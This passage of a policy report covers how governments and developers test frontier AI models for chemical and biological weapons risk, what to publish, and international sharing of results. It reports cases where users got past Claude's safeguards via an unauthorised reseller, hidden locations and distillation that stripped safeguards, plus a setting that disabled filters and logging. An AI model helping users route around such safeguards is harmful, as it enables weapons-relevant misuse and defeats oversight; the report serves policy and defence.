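| Release of the weights, customer fine-tuning or major new features, if the old assessment no longer fits | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | OpenAI | No fixed number of days |
| Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Anthropic's policy, 2025 versions | Anthropic | On reaching either point |
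| Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 version | Google DeepMind | On reaching either point, as an aim |

A rule based on compute is easy to apply, but it would not cover a model that became more dangerous because somebody connected it to better laboratory software. The European and OpenAI rules cover that case, but they leave the company to decide whether a change matters. The six-month limit is a useful backstop because it applies even if nobody notices a change.

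All of these duties fall on developers. No trigger in the table requires a government institute to repeat its own test, or a developer to tell a foreign institute that that institute's earlier result no longer holds. The European AI Office would receive an updated report, but testers in Japan or Kenya might go on relying on the old one.

### Britain's running record

For its first two years, Britain's AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies. It then published trends from those tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as its first public overview of the field.

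The main baseline for chemistry and biology is the performance of people with doctorates. Models first matched them on open-ended questions in 2024 and outperformed them by up to 60% by the time of the report. The best models were up to 90% better than the experts at advising on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. The institute also found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a demanding laboratory procedure.

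These figures are easy to misread. The 60% is relative, so if experts score 40 out of 100 on a test, a model that is 60% better scores 64 and still gets a lot wrong. "Up to" refers to the best result, and other models did less well. The report's most quotable finding, that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, comes from cyber tests rather than chemistry tests and refers to the length of the tasks that models can finish.

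The comparison has other limits. UK AISI published aggregated results, so another institute can't use them to check its own score for a particular model. Because the trend runs across successive models, it shows how fast the best available model is improving, but not whether an update made one company's chatbot more dangerous. The expert baseline also becomes less useful once every new model beats it, and the published figures are now a year old.

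If each institute repeats its own evaluation, governments that aren't ready to exchange transcripts could at least compare trends, which is a large advantage for international work. Suppose British markers consistently give 4 points more than Japanese ones. The two countries' scores will differ for every model, but if each country keeps its questions and marking constant, both sets of scores will rise by the same amount from one year to the next.

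### What companies see in real use

A test shows what a model could do to help an attacker. Developers of closed models hold records of real use, which can show whether anyone is trying to get such help. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It wrote that it knew of no company that had published such evidence before.

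According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), researchers in two of the cases wanted help with work that enhances dangerous viruses. The third involved a grant application about other viruses, and the last two concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified and, at least in the first case, passed its findings to other AI companies and government authorities.

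Anthropic's safeguards had mixed results. In the first case, they blocked the original requests. In the second, they kept a researcher to older, weaker models for several weeks and thousands of messages, during which Claude's help was mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller got one of the stronger models to draft a whole application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because of the project's dual-use nature and stated aim. Most of the toxin work also went through, as intended, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were scientists studying new compounds with possible medical uses.

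None of the users in these cases stated a plan to hurt people, so Anthropic had to infer what they might be doing. According to NTI, the company combined technical and social signs. The technical signs included whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and how capable the model was. The social signs were the user's country, the credibility of the institution, how mature the research was, and whether the user hid their identity or location.

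The last sign is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, and any scientist there who wanted to use it, even for cancer research, would have had to hide their location. The fifth case is harder to explain that way, because the researcher also told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme. The researcher could have been hiding work on a weapon, or just keeping unpublished work secret, as scientists ordinarily do.

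Readers of the same evidence have drawn quite different conclusions. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. Anthropic claims much less. It withheld the names of countries and institutions, called the people involved working scientists, and did not assert that they intended harm. It takes the cases as evidence that states of concern run significant dual-use research and get around its access controls, but does not claim that Claude has brought an attack closer.

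The published facts support the narrower reading. They don't show that anyone was building a weapon, and the plan in the second case was still at a very early stage. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That figure is more useful than the five cases because it gives some idea of how rare worrying cases are, although it covers only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions.

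Google had published its own account two days earlier, in the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to NTI, the account concerns a single incident in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. That request is much more explicit than a grant application. Anthropic thinks such open malice often indicates an unsophisticated user, since a capable state programme would make its requests look medical. If so, the easiest cases to identify may be among the least dangerous.

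Monitoring also misses some use. Anthropic has agreed not to keep any conversations from some business customers, and people in the first case reached Claude through such a service. The operator they relied on was back within days of the ban and later sent sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from other companies. A single company therefore sees only part of what a determined user does.

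Anthropic has also failed to monitor traffic that it could have monitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic could review the traffic afterwards only because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

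Governments should be careful about using the number of such cases to measure misuse. If Anthropic reports ten next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. The disclosures are more useful for deciding what to test. Most benchmarks and uplift studies cover novices or single tasks, while the people in these cases were trained scientists who wanted help with planning, data analysis and paperwork over several weeks. An institute could design a harmless project that involves the same kinds of work and measure how much time a model saves.

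### Models that nobody can monitor

This second source of evidence is lost with open-weight models. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they ask and no account to ban. This privacy would also hide a weapons project, though NTIA counts it among the benefits of open models because a hospital can use one without sending patients' data to anyone.

Capabilities can also move from monitored models to unmonitored ones. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude without permission and on a huge scale. Two of them, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish open-weight models. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contained little biology, and the original's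 safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so independent tests of its claims would be valuable.

Officials and researchers have proposed several substitutes for monitoring, most of which take effect before release or outside the model altogether:

- Developers could release a model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first, so that problems appear while they can still stop. NTIA describes this approach.
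- They could weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before publishing it. NTIA thought this might work but found little evidence on how well such protections hold up.
- Governments could limit access to the most sensitive training data. The experts whom Bettelheim and Owens cite are most worried about data that connects a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.
- Testers could treat the best closed models as a forecast of what open ones will soon do, as in NTIA's cycle.
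- Large models usually run in commercial data centres, so the companies that own the computers may notice some misuse. Smaller models can escape this.

Early testing is the most important of these, and it has to be harsher than for a closed model. Testers should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and train the model further on specialist material, and measure what the model can do after that.

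Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, doubts that focusing on general-purpose models will do much good. He argues that stronger safeguards on them probably won't prevent biological threats, because specialised tools matter most for design. He also thinks that AI still can't invent a wholly new virus and that anyone who wants to make one needs the biology supply chain, so the best defence is to get better at fighting pandemics of known viruses. His argument strongly supports spending on vaccines and treatments, but is weaker as a case against repeated testing. General-purpose models increasingly operate the specialised tools, and health officials would want to know when a beginner could first use the two together.

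### Lighter tests for small changes

Constant testing is expensive and could slow the release of useful improvements. This objection is clearly right for uplift studies. The virology trial took most of a summer, and a developer might change its model several times during a study that long.

Most updates don't need the full set of tests. The EU Code already lets a company skip the six-monthly report for a model that hasn't changed. When a model has changed, testers could run a short screening test and move to the full set only if the result looks different from the earlier version's. Suppose an institute keeps 200 hard questions private and gives them to both the new version and the last one it tested fully. The two versions do equally well on 180 questions. Of the other 20, the new version alone gets 15 right and the old version alone gets 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least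 that uneven would turn up only about once in 24 tries, so the institute has a reason to investigate. If the split were 12 to 8, the institute could let the update pass, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

Testers should compare each update with the last fully tested version, because if they compared it with the one just before it, six updates could add 2 points each without any of them looking unusual, and the model would have gained 12. The screening questions should still separate strong models from weak ones, and Ellison and colleagues' method can identify questions that do. The institute should replace some of the questions regularly in case they leak. Every year or so, a full study with human participants could check whether a higher screening score still means that the model gives a novice more help.

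A test like this needs no new volunteers, and software can do much of the marking. For a closed model, developers could offer the update to a small group of users while testers finish, and withdraw it if the result is bad. Developers can't withdraw open weights once they are released, so the full test has to come first, even if that delays the release by a few weeks.

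## Decide what to publish and what to hold back

If a government institute announces that a new model gives no meaningful help with chemical weapons, anyone who wants to check this needs to know how many questions the testers asked, who marked the answers, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Without those details, readers can only rely on the institute's reputation. But if the institute published everything, it would release a list of weapons questions with the correct answers.

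Most of what outsiders need to know about a test is safe to publish. Knowing that it had 500 questions, or that two chemists checked each one, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The hazardous parts are the questions and answers, the requests that got past the safeguards, and sometimes the pattern of scores. If a model scores 40% in four topics and 90% in a fifth, an attacker who sees a table of scores by topic will know where to start. The average, 50%, doesn't reveal the strong topic, but it makes the model look mediocre when it excels in one area. The institute could publish the average and add that the model crossed a threshold in one topic, without naming the topic.

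Evaluators also withhold information for reasons unrelated to weapons. A developer may want to hide its training methods from competitors, an institute may want to keep its test questions out of the next model's training data, and either may want to hide a mistake. These motives justify very different amounts of secrecy, and readers can't tell which one applies unless the evaluator states the reason.

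### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice on what evaluators should share, which ISED published as part of a series by members of the Network, starts from a presumption of openness. The institute wants every evaluator to report at least:

- why they ran the test, and which uses of the model the result applies to
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, with its settings
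- how far readers can rely on the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest, such as a tie to the developer

How safe a model looks depends on the use being considered. Suppose a model gives in to one dangerous request in a hundred. That looks fairly safe for a single try by an ordinary user, but someone who makes 300 attempts, each with the same independent chance, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute therefore wants evaluators to specify whether a result describes a typical user, a specialist, or a malicious user who rewords the same question hundreds of times.

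It also recommends explaining how the answers were marked. If a second AI model marked them, readers should learn which model it was, what instructions it had, and how much of its marking people checked. An automated marker can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as counting vague answers as refusals.

How much detail an evaluator gives should depend on who will read it. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings so that they can fix the weaknesses testers found.

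When a CBRN dataset is too dangerous to release, the Canadian institute would still let evaluators show it to carefully vetted people with a legitimate need. Everyone else would get an account of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, some descriptive facts about it, and perhaps some invented examples. For example, the public might learn that twelve chemists wrote 400 short-answer questions in English in 2026, that two reviewers answered each question without seeing the answer key, and that the evaluators dropped any question the reviewers disagreed on. A harmless question in the same format could show what the model had to do.

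This is a good substitute for judging whether the evaluators were careful, but a poor one for judging whether they asked the right questions. Readers can't tell whether the harmless example is typical, and careless evaluators would naturally pick one of their better questions, so someone with the right background still has to look at the real questions.

The institute also recommends holding back questions to protect the test, even when they are not dangerous. Suppose evaluators publish 100 questions and keep 300 similar ones private. If a later model gets 80% of the published questions right but only 65% of the private ones, it has probably learned some of the published answers in training, and the evaluators can use the 65% instead. Nobody has settled how much to withhold. The Canadian institute thinks a large proportion may be necessary, because developers can use the published questions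 to generate similar ones and train on those.

The guidance's main weakness is that evaluators decide for themselves what is too sensitive to publish. There is no procedure for outsiders who think an institute has hidden too much, or for developers who think it has published too much.

### Reporting standards for companies

Most published CBRN results come from developers, which write their reports quickly, around the time they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what such a report should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and developers following it would report on six subjects:

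- the threat: which dangerous ability the test concerns, what score would confirm or rule out that ability, and a sample question with the model's response
- the test: how many questions there were, how the evaluators wrote the marking criteria, who or what did the marking, and how well the markers agreed
- the model: the exact version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance
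- the scores: the average or maximum, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- the comparison: how people did on the same test and who they were, or why the developer used no human baseline
- the conclusion: how risky the developer thinks the model is, what evidence would prove this wrong, how it expects models to do in the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what the results mean

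Leaving out one of these can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses 80 of 100 questions and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. Its developer can truthfully report a score of 15%. With the safeguards off, the same model might score 75%, which is the figure that matters if someone gets around the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work that found developers reporting only results from models with safeguards. They also give a milder example: OpenAI changed an existing biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change probably improved the test, but outsiders can't compare the score with anyone else's unless the company documents exactly what it changed.

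The last subject on the list is the least familiar and possibly the most useful. Stating beforehand what would disprove a conclusion has the same advantage as fixing cut-offs before a test. The time allowed for interpreting results also matters, since a team that gets them the evening before a launch is unlikely to stop the launch.

The developer leaves out details that are too dangerous to publish, such as a sample question about weapons, and gives them to an independent third party like a government AI institute. The third party examines them and writes a statement, which the developer includes in the public report. Readers learn from the statement that someone with no stake in the launch has examined what was withheld.

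That depends a lot on the third party. UK AISI and the American testing centre rely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, so they have some reason to phrase criticism gently. The field is also small, which makes overlaps hard to avoid. Two of the people who wrote the standard worked at METR at the time and two at SecureBio, and Anthropic now uses both organisations as evaluators. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to declare connections of this kind.

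STREAM also has a narrow scope. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test with a complete write-up would score well. It gives only preliminary guidance on studies with human participants, and version 1 leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. Outsiders can use its criteria to grade a company's report. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety policies, so the low scores they gave don't show how well those companies report their tests.

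The G7 countries have a broader and much looser scheme. In October 2023 they agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which is voluntary and meant for developers of advanced AI. The risks it tells developers to look for include AI lowering the barriers to CBRN weapons, including for non-state actors. The OECD launched a matching questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the companies' answers. Companies describe how they define, identify and test for risks in general, but they don't have to give a score, name a threshold or describe any particular CBRN test. One company can therefore write several paragraphs about biological weapons while another mentions them in half a sentence. An official could use the answers to find out whether a company has a process at all, and in which countries companies normally have one, but not to judge a specific model.

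### Washington becomes more secretive

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the testing centre at NIST to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The pause was to last while the government put Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing, into effect, and the centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Five months later the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

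The halt has been partial. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites a July assessment by the centre and UK AISI that NIST put on its website. It covered the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October the private company Scale AI released results from DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, under its agreement with the centre, and the centre's draft advice on methods for uplift studies came out in November. But outsiders have mostly lost the centre's own findings about the leading American models, which are the ones most people use.

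The White House has also not published its AI testing framework. In early August it would not say who had seen the document or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it, so companies have been relying largely on memory. It also reports that the framework gives companies no process for telling the public about real incidents that their models cause before release.

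The main American framework for testing AI models before release covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), and does not restrict open models after their release. This matters a good deal for CBRN risk because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. The public knows about this exclusion only because people briefed on the meetings talked to reporters.

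The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The national cyber director's office has declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

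The government has explained little of this publicly. The Journal reported that the pause on reports came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for a pause, because officials might want a few months to decide how to handle findings that could help an attacker.

It is harder to find a reason for hiding the framework. The order requires the benchmark for cyber capabilities to be classified but leaves officials free to publish the rest. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists the subjects that the rules on government access were expected to cover, such as confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. Such rules are fairly ordinary, and it is difficult to see how an attacker would use them. The White House declined to comment to Axios.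 Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

Critics come from both parties. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Khanna asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the blocking of the reports and the removal of documents about the centre's testing agreements with companies. He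 was mainly concerned with the centre's work on Chinese propaganda and censorship, not weapons. Nolan reports a commercial objection, that the government may be giving the companies it briefed a head start.

Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its annual budget is only about an eighth of its British counterpart's. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its original findings with what officials later claim.

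The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison is only partly fair, because AI test data, unlike crash data, could help someone cause harm. It works better for the conclusions of the tests. Officials could publish which models they tested, when, for which of the four kinds of weapon, and whether each model crossed a threshold, while keeping the questions and detailed scores classified. Allies would benefit too, because they may not get early access to the models themselves. Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with that access.

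### How withheld evidence changed a review

If the public can't see the evidence, a reviewer from outside the company can examine it. In a recent example, outside reviewers saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). The example concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rather than CBRN weapons.

The reviewers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave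 well. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

So, at least in METR's judgement, even a careful reader of the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. The same could easily happen with a CBRN report. The average score and dataset description might be accurate, while the withheld transcripts showed the safeguards failing in a way that no average would reveal.

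Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers who know that a company can veto a review have to wonder whether others were blocked.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study the material and publish their evidence and conclusions instead.

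The first results, in November, lacked most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had redacted it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, including one that was awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

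METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its own findings depended on that material. It used this right to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Reviewers of CBRN tests should insist on the same right, and should also give the reason for each gap. A report on biological risk may have a dangerous detail and a trade secret on the same page, and a company could easily claim that it removed the trade secret for safety.

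Some researchers think this kind of review is a weak foundation, however good the terms. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where nobody has settled how to measure the risk and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. The argument is weaker for chemical and biological risks, where McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement on thresholds than for many other risks, and where a reviewer can repeat part of a test. It is still a good reason to ask reviewers for specific checks instead of a general opinion. Readers learn much more from "The reviewer marked 50 answers again and agreed with 48 of the marks" than from "The reviewer found the evaluation satisfactory".

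### One result written three ways

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model, which it calls Model K, with 500 private questions about faults in written chemistry procedures, 100 on each of five topics. The model gets 68 right in each of four topics and 88 in the fifth, so its overall score is 72%. The institute had decided beforehand to begin a study with volunteers if the model scored above 75% in any topic. It also turned on the safeguards and made 200 requests that they should have stopped, and the model answered 12.

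The public version could read:

> The institute tested Model K, version 2.1, to decide whether to study how much it helps people with chemistry. Testers turned off its safeguards and asked it 500 private questions about faults in written laboratory procedures. Chemists wrote the questions, and other chemists checked them. The model answered 72% correctly, give or take about 4 points. Twenty chemistry graduates with internet access averaged 51%. In at least one topic, the model exceeded the level at which the institute had promised to begin a study with volunteers, and that study starts next month. Nobody carried out the procedures, so the score does not measure laboratory skill. With its safeguards on, the model refused 94% of the requests that it should have refused. The developer has corrected the main weakness. The institute is withholding the questions, the topics and the details of the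 failures because they could help someone cause harm. A second institute has read them, marked 50 answers again and agreed with 48 of the marks. The developer provided access to the model and did not pay for the test.

For trusted bodies, such as another government's testing institute, the report could continue:

> The model scored 68% in four topics and 88% in the fifth. A classified annex names the topics and explains why specialists consider the fifth a fair stand-in for a skill that matters. One of the six specialists disagreed, and the annex includes her reasons. The marking instructions, model settings and graduates' scores by topic are attached. Vetted staff who need to see the questions may read them at the institute but may not take copies.

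The developer would get a different document:

> The model answered 12 of the 200 requests that its safeguards should have stopped. Ten of these failures had the same cause. The sealed attachment contains the 12 transcripts and explains the cause. The institute will test the fix with new requests before it publishes anything about the failures. It is not sending the 500 chemistry questions, the answers or the specialists' annex.

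The developer learns the most about the failures but never sees the chemistry questions, because it could train the next model on them, even by accident. The other government sees where the model is strong but has less use for the exact requests that got past the safeguards.

An attacker who reads the public version learns that Model K is good at one part of chemistry, but not which part. That risk seems acceptable because everyone else learns that the model crossed the threshold and that the institute kept its promise to act. If the developer had refused to correct the weakness, the institute could still have published the 94% figure and the refusal after a fixed deadline, without describing how the 12 requests got through.

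## Share findings among allied governments

The fuller version of the Model K report, meant for trusted bodies, is useful only if another government has an institute that can understand it, a safe place to keep it and permission to receive it. Ten governments belong to a network that could in principle handle such exchanges, but almost all the published cooperation on biological risk has been between the United States and Britain. The White House interrupted that cooperation in September 2026.

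### The Network, before and after "safety"

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, and the institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The members, unchanged since, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group was very informal at first. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that it had no stated procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and called it more a gathering of entities than an entity itself.

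In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "AI Safety Institutes". Britain took over as coordinator for 2026. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably mattered too. Howard Lutnick had taken "safety" out of the American institute's name six months earlier, and governments can belong to a measurement network without agreeing that AI is dangerous or needs regulation.

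According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American testing centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests. These are unusual aims for a scientific collaboration, but they give Washington a reason to stay. The other members would probably lose more from an American departure than from a change to the network's name.

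Members published the results of the San Diego meeting on 13 February 2026, ahead of the India AI Impact Summit. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points of agreement. Several, such as deciding the purpose of a test before running it, also appear in the Network's later guidance. Members wanted evaluators to report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that policymakers can follow, and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in English may fail elsewhere.

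The members did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be, or on what to share when disclosing a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Both questions matter for CBRN work. Without a common template, a foreign report may omit a setting that the receiving institute needs to interpret the score.

For the India summit, the members planned to compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses and agree on priorities. Their next documents, released in Seoul in July, were the best practice guidance on automated tests and papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on three of the questions left open in San Diego. So the Network has mostly given its members common methods, and has published no joint finding on any model's CBRN risks.

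### Three joint exercises, none on weapons

The members have also tested models together. The first exercise, in November 2024, was a trial run covering general knowledge, invented answers and languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, in which Singapore, Japan and Britain led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

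The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the members divided the work. Singapore led the half that tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote some of the tasks and tools. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked the marking of the English data, and six institutes translated the material and marked the results in their own languages.

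In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases. Even for the best combinations of model and risk, the rate was only about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The members caution that the dataset was small and that the two exercises used different models and topics.

Two other AI models marked the agents' behaviour, and people checked the marks. One model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose people judge 40 of 100 runs safe, and a marker disagrees with them on 25, passing 20 that they failed and failing 5 that they passed. It would report 55 safe runs. An ally that received only that figure would think the agent was much safer than it was.

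Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models on public benchmarks and changed the settings to see what affected the scores. More randomness in the answers made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text the models could generate per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found software faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Five institutes shared the job of reading the transcripts.

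None of the three exercises covered CBRN risk. That was a sensible start, because ten governments can exchange transcripts about fraud without worrying much about who reads them, and most of the lessons apply to other subjects. A faulty simulated laboratory could make a model's chemistry skills look harmless, just as faulty software may have made these models look worse at hacking. But the exercises are no evidence that the members can exchange anything sensitive. The United States, which has much of the relevant weapons expertise, is also missing from the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises.

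A smaller group of institutes may suit CBRN testing better, because two institutes can agree on how to handle a sensitive question set more easily than ten can, and fewer people have to see it. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a test by a group this small, in which Korean and Singaporean testers checked whether agents leaked data during routine customer service and office work.

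### American and British tests of single models

The American and British institutes have gone further and tested individual models before release, in biology among other areas. They began with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024. According to NIST, the institutes had access for a limited period, ran "separate but complementary tests" in four areas, and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's public release. In December they published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which covered hacking, biology and software development.

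MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out that the institutes gave only the American results for the biology part of their first "joint" exercise. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether British testers would have reached the same conclusion, which is the main thing they could have learned from a second test. The institutes may have had good security reasons for leaving out the British results.

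Cooperation on biology continued after that, but less was published about it. In September 2025 OpenAI described parallel work with the two institutes that included evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities and attacking its safeguards against biological misuse. No joint result on a named model's biological abilities appears to have been published since the one on o1.

The most recent joint assessment, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, covered only hacking. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The testers found that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone told it to and gave it initial access. However, The Decoder reports that it never achieved a full exploit on 41 harder tasks, while the leading American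 models achieved 20.

An eleven-day gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights gives governments useful time for joint testing, because the developer can still reconsider the release. Biological risks deserved a place in that assessment at least as much as hacking did, because companies can patch their software after a dangerous model becomes public, but health officials have no equally quick defence against a new biological threat.

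### Seventeen days without new models

These tests depend on American companies being free to show their models to British officials. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. Only selected American organisations could use it. Mythos shares its underlying model with the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but vetted researchers can use Mythos for sensitive work in biology and cybersecurity that Fable blocks. UK AISI therefore lost early access to the version most useful for assessing CBRN risk.

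Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5, the previous version, had also been limited to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI was allowed to test it. Politico provided an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that it was entitled to go first "Because they're American companies".

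The White House reversed its ban on 11 October, according to the Telegraph. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and that the restored access covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. The interruption lasted about a month if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

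The official's argument makes some sense for hacking. If a new model can find flaws in American government computers, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model. The argument works poorly for chemistry and biology, where the United States can fix very little with a few weeks' head start. A second group of specialists might also find a weakness in the safeguards while the developer can still correct it. The White House could have kept its review and let British testers work on CBRN risk at the same time.

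### What governments can give each other

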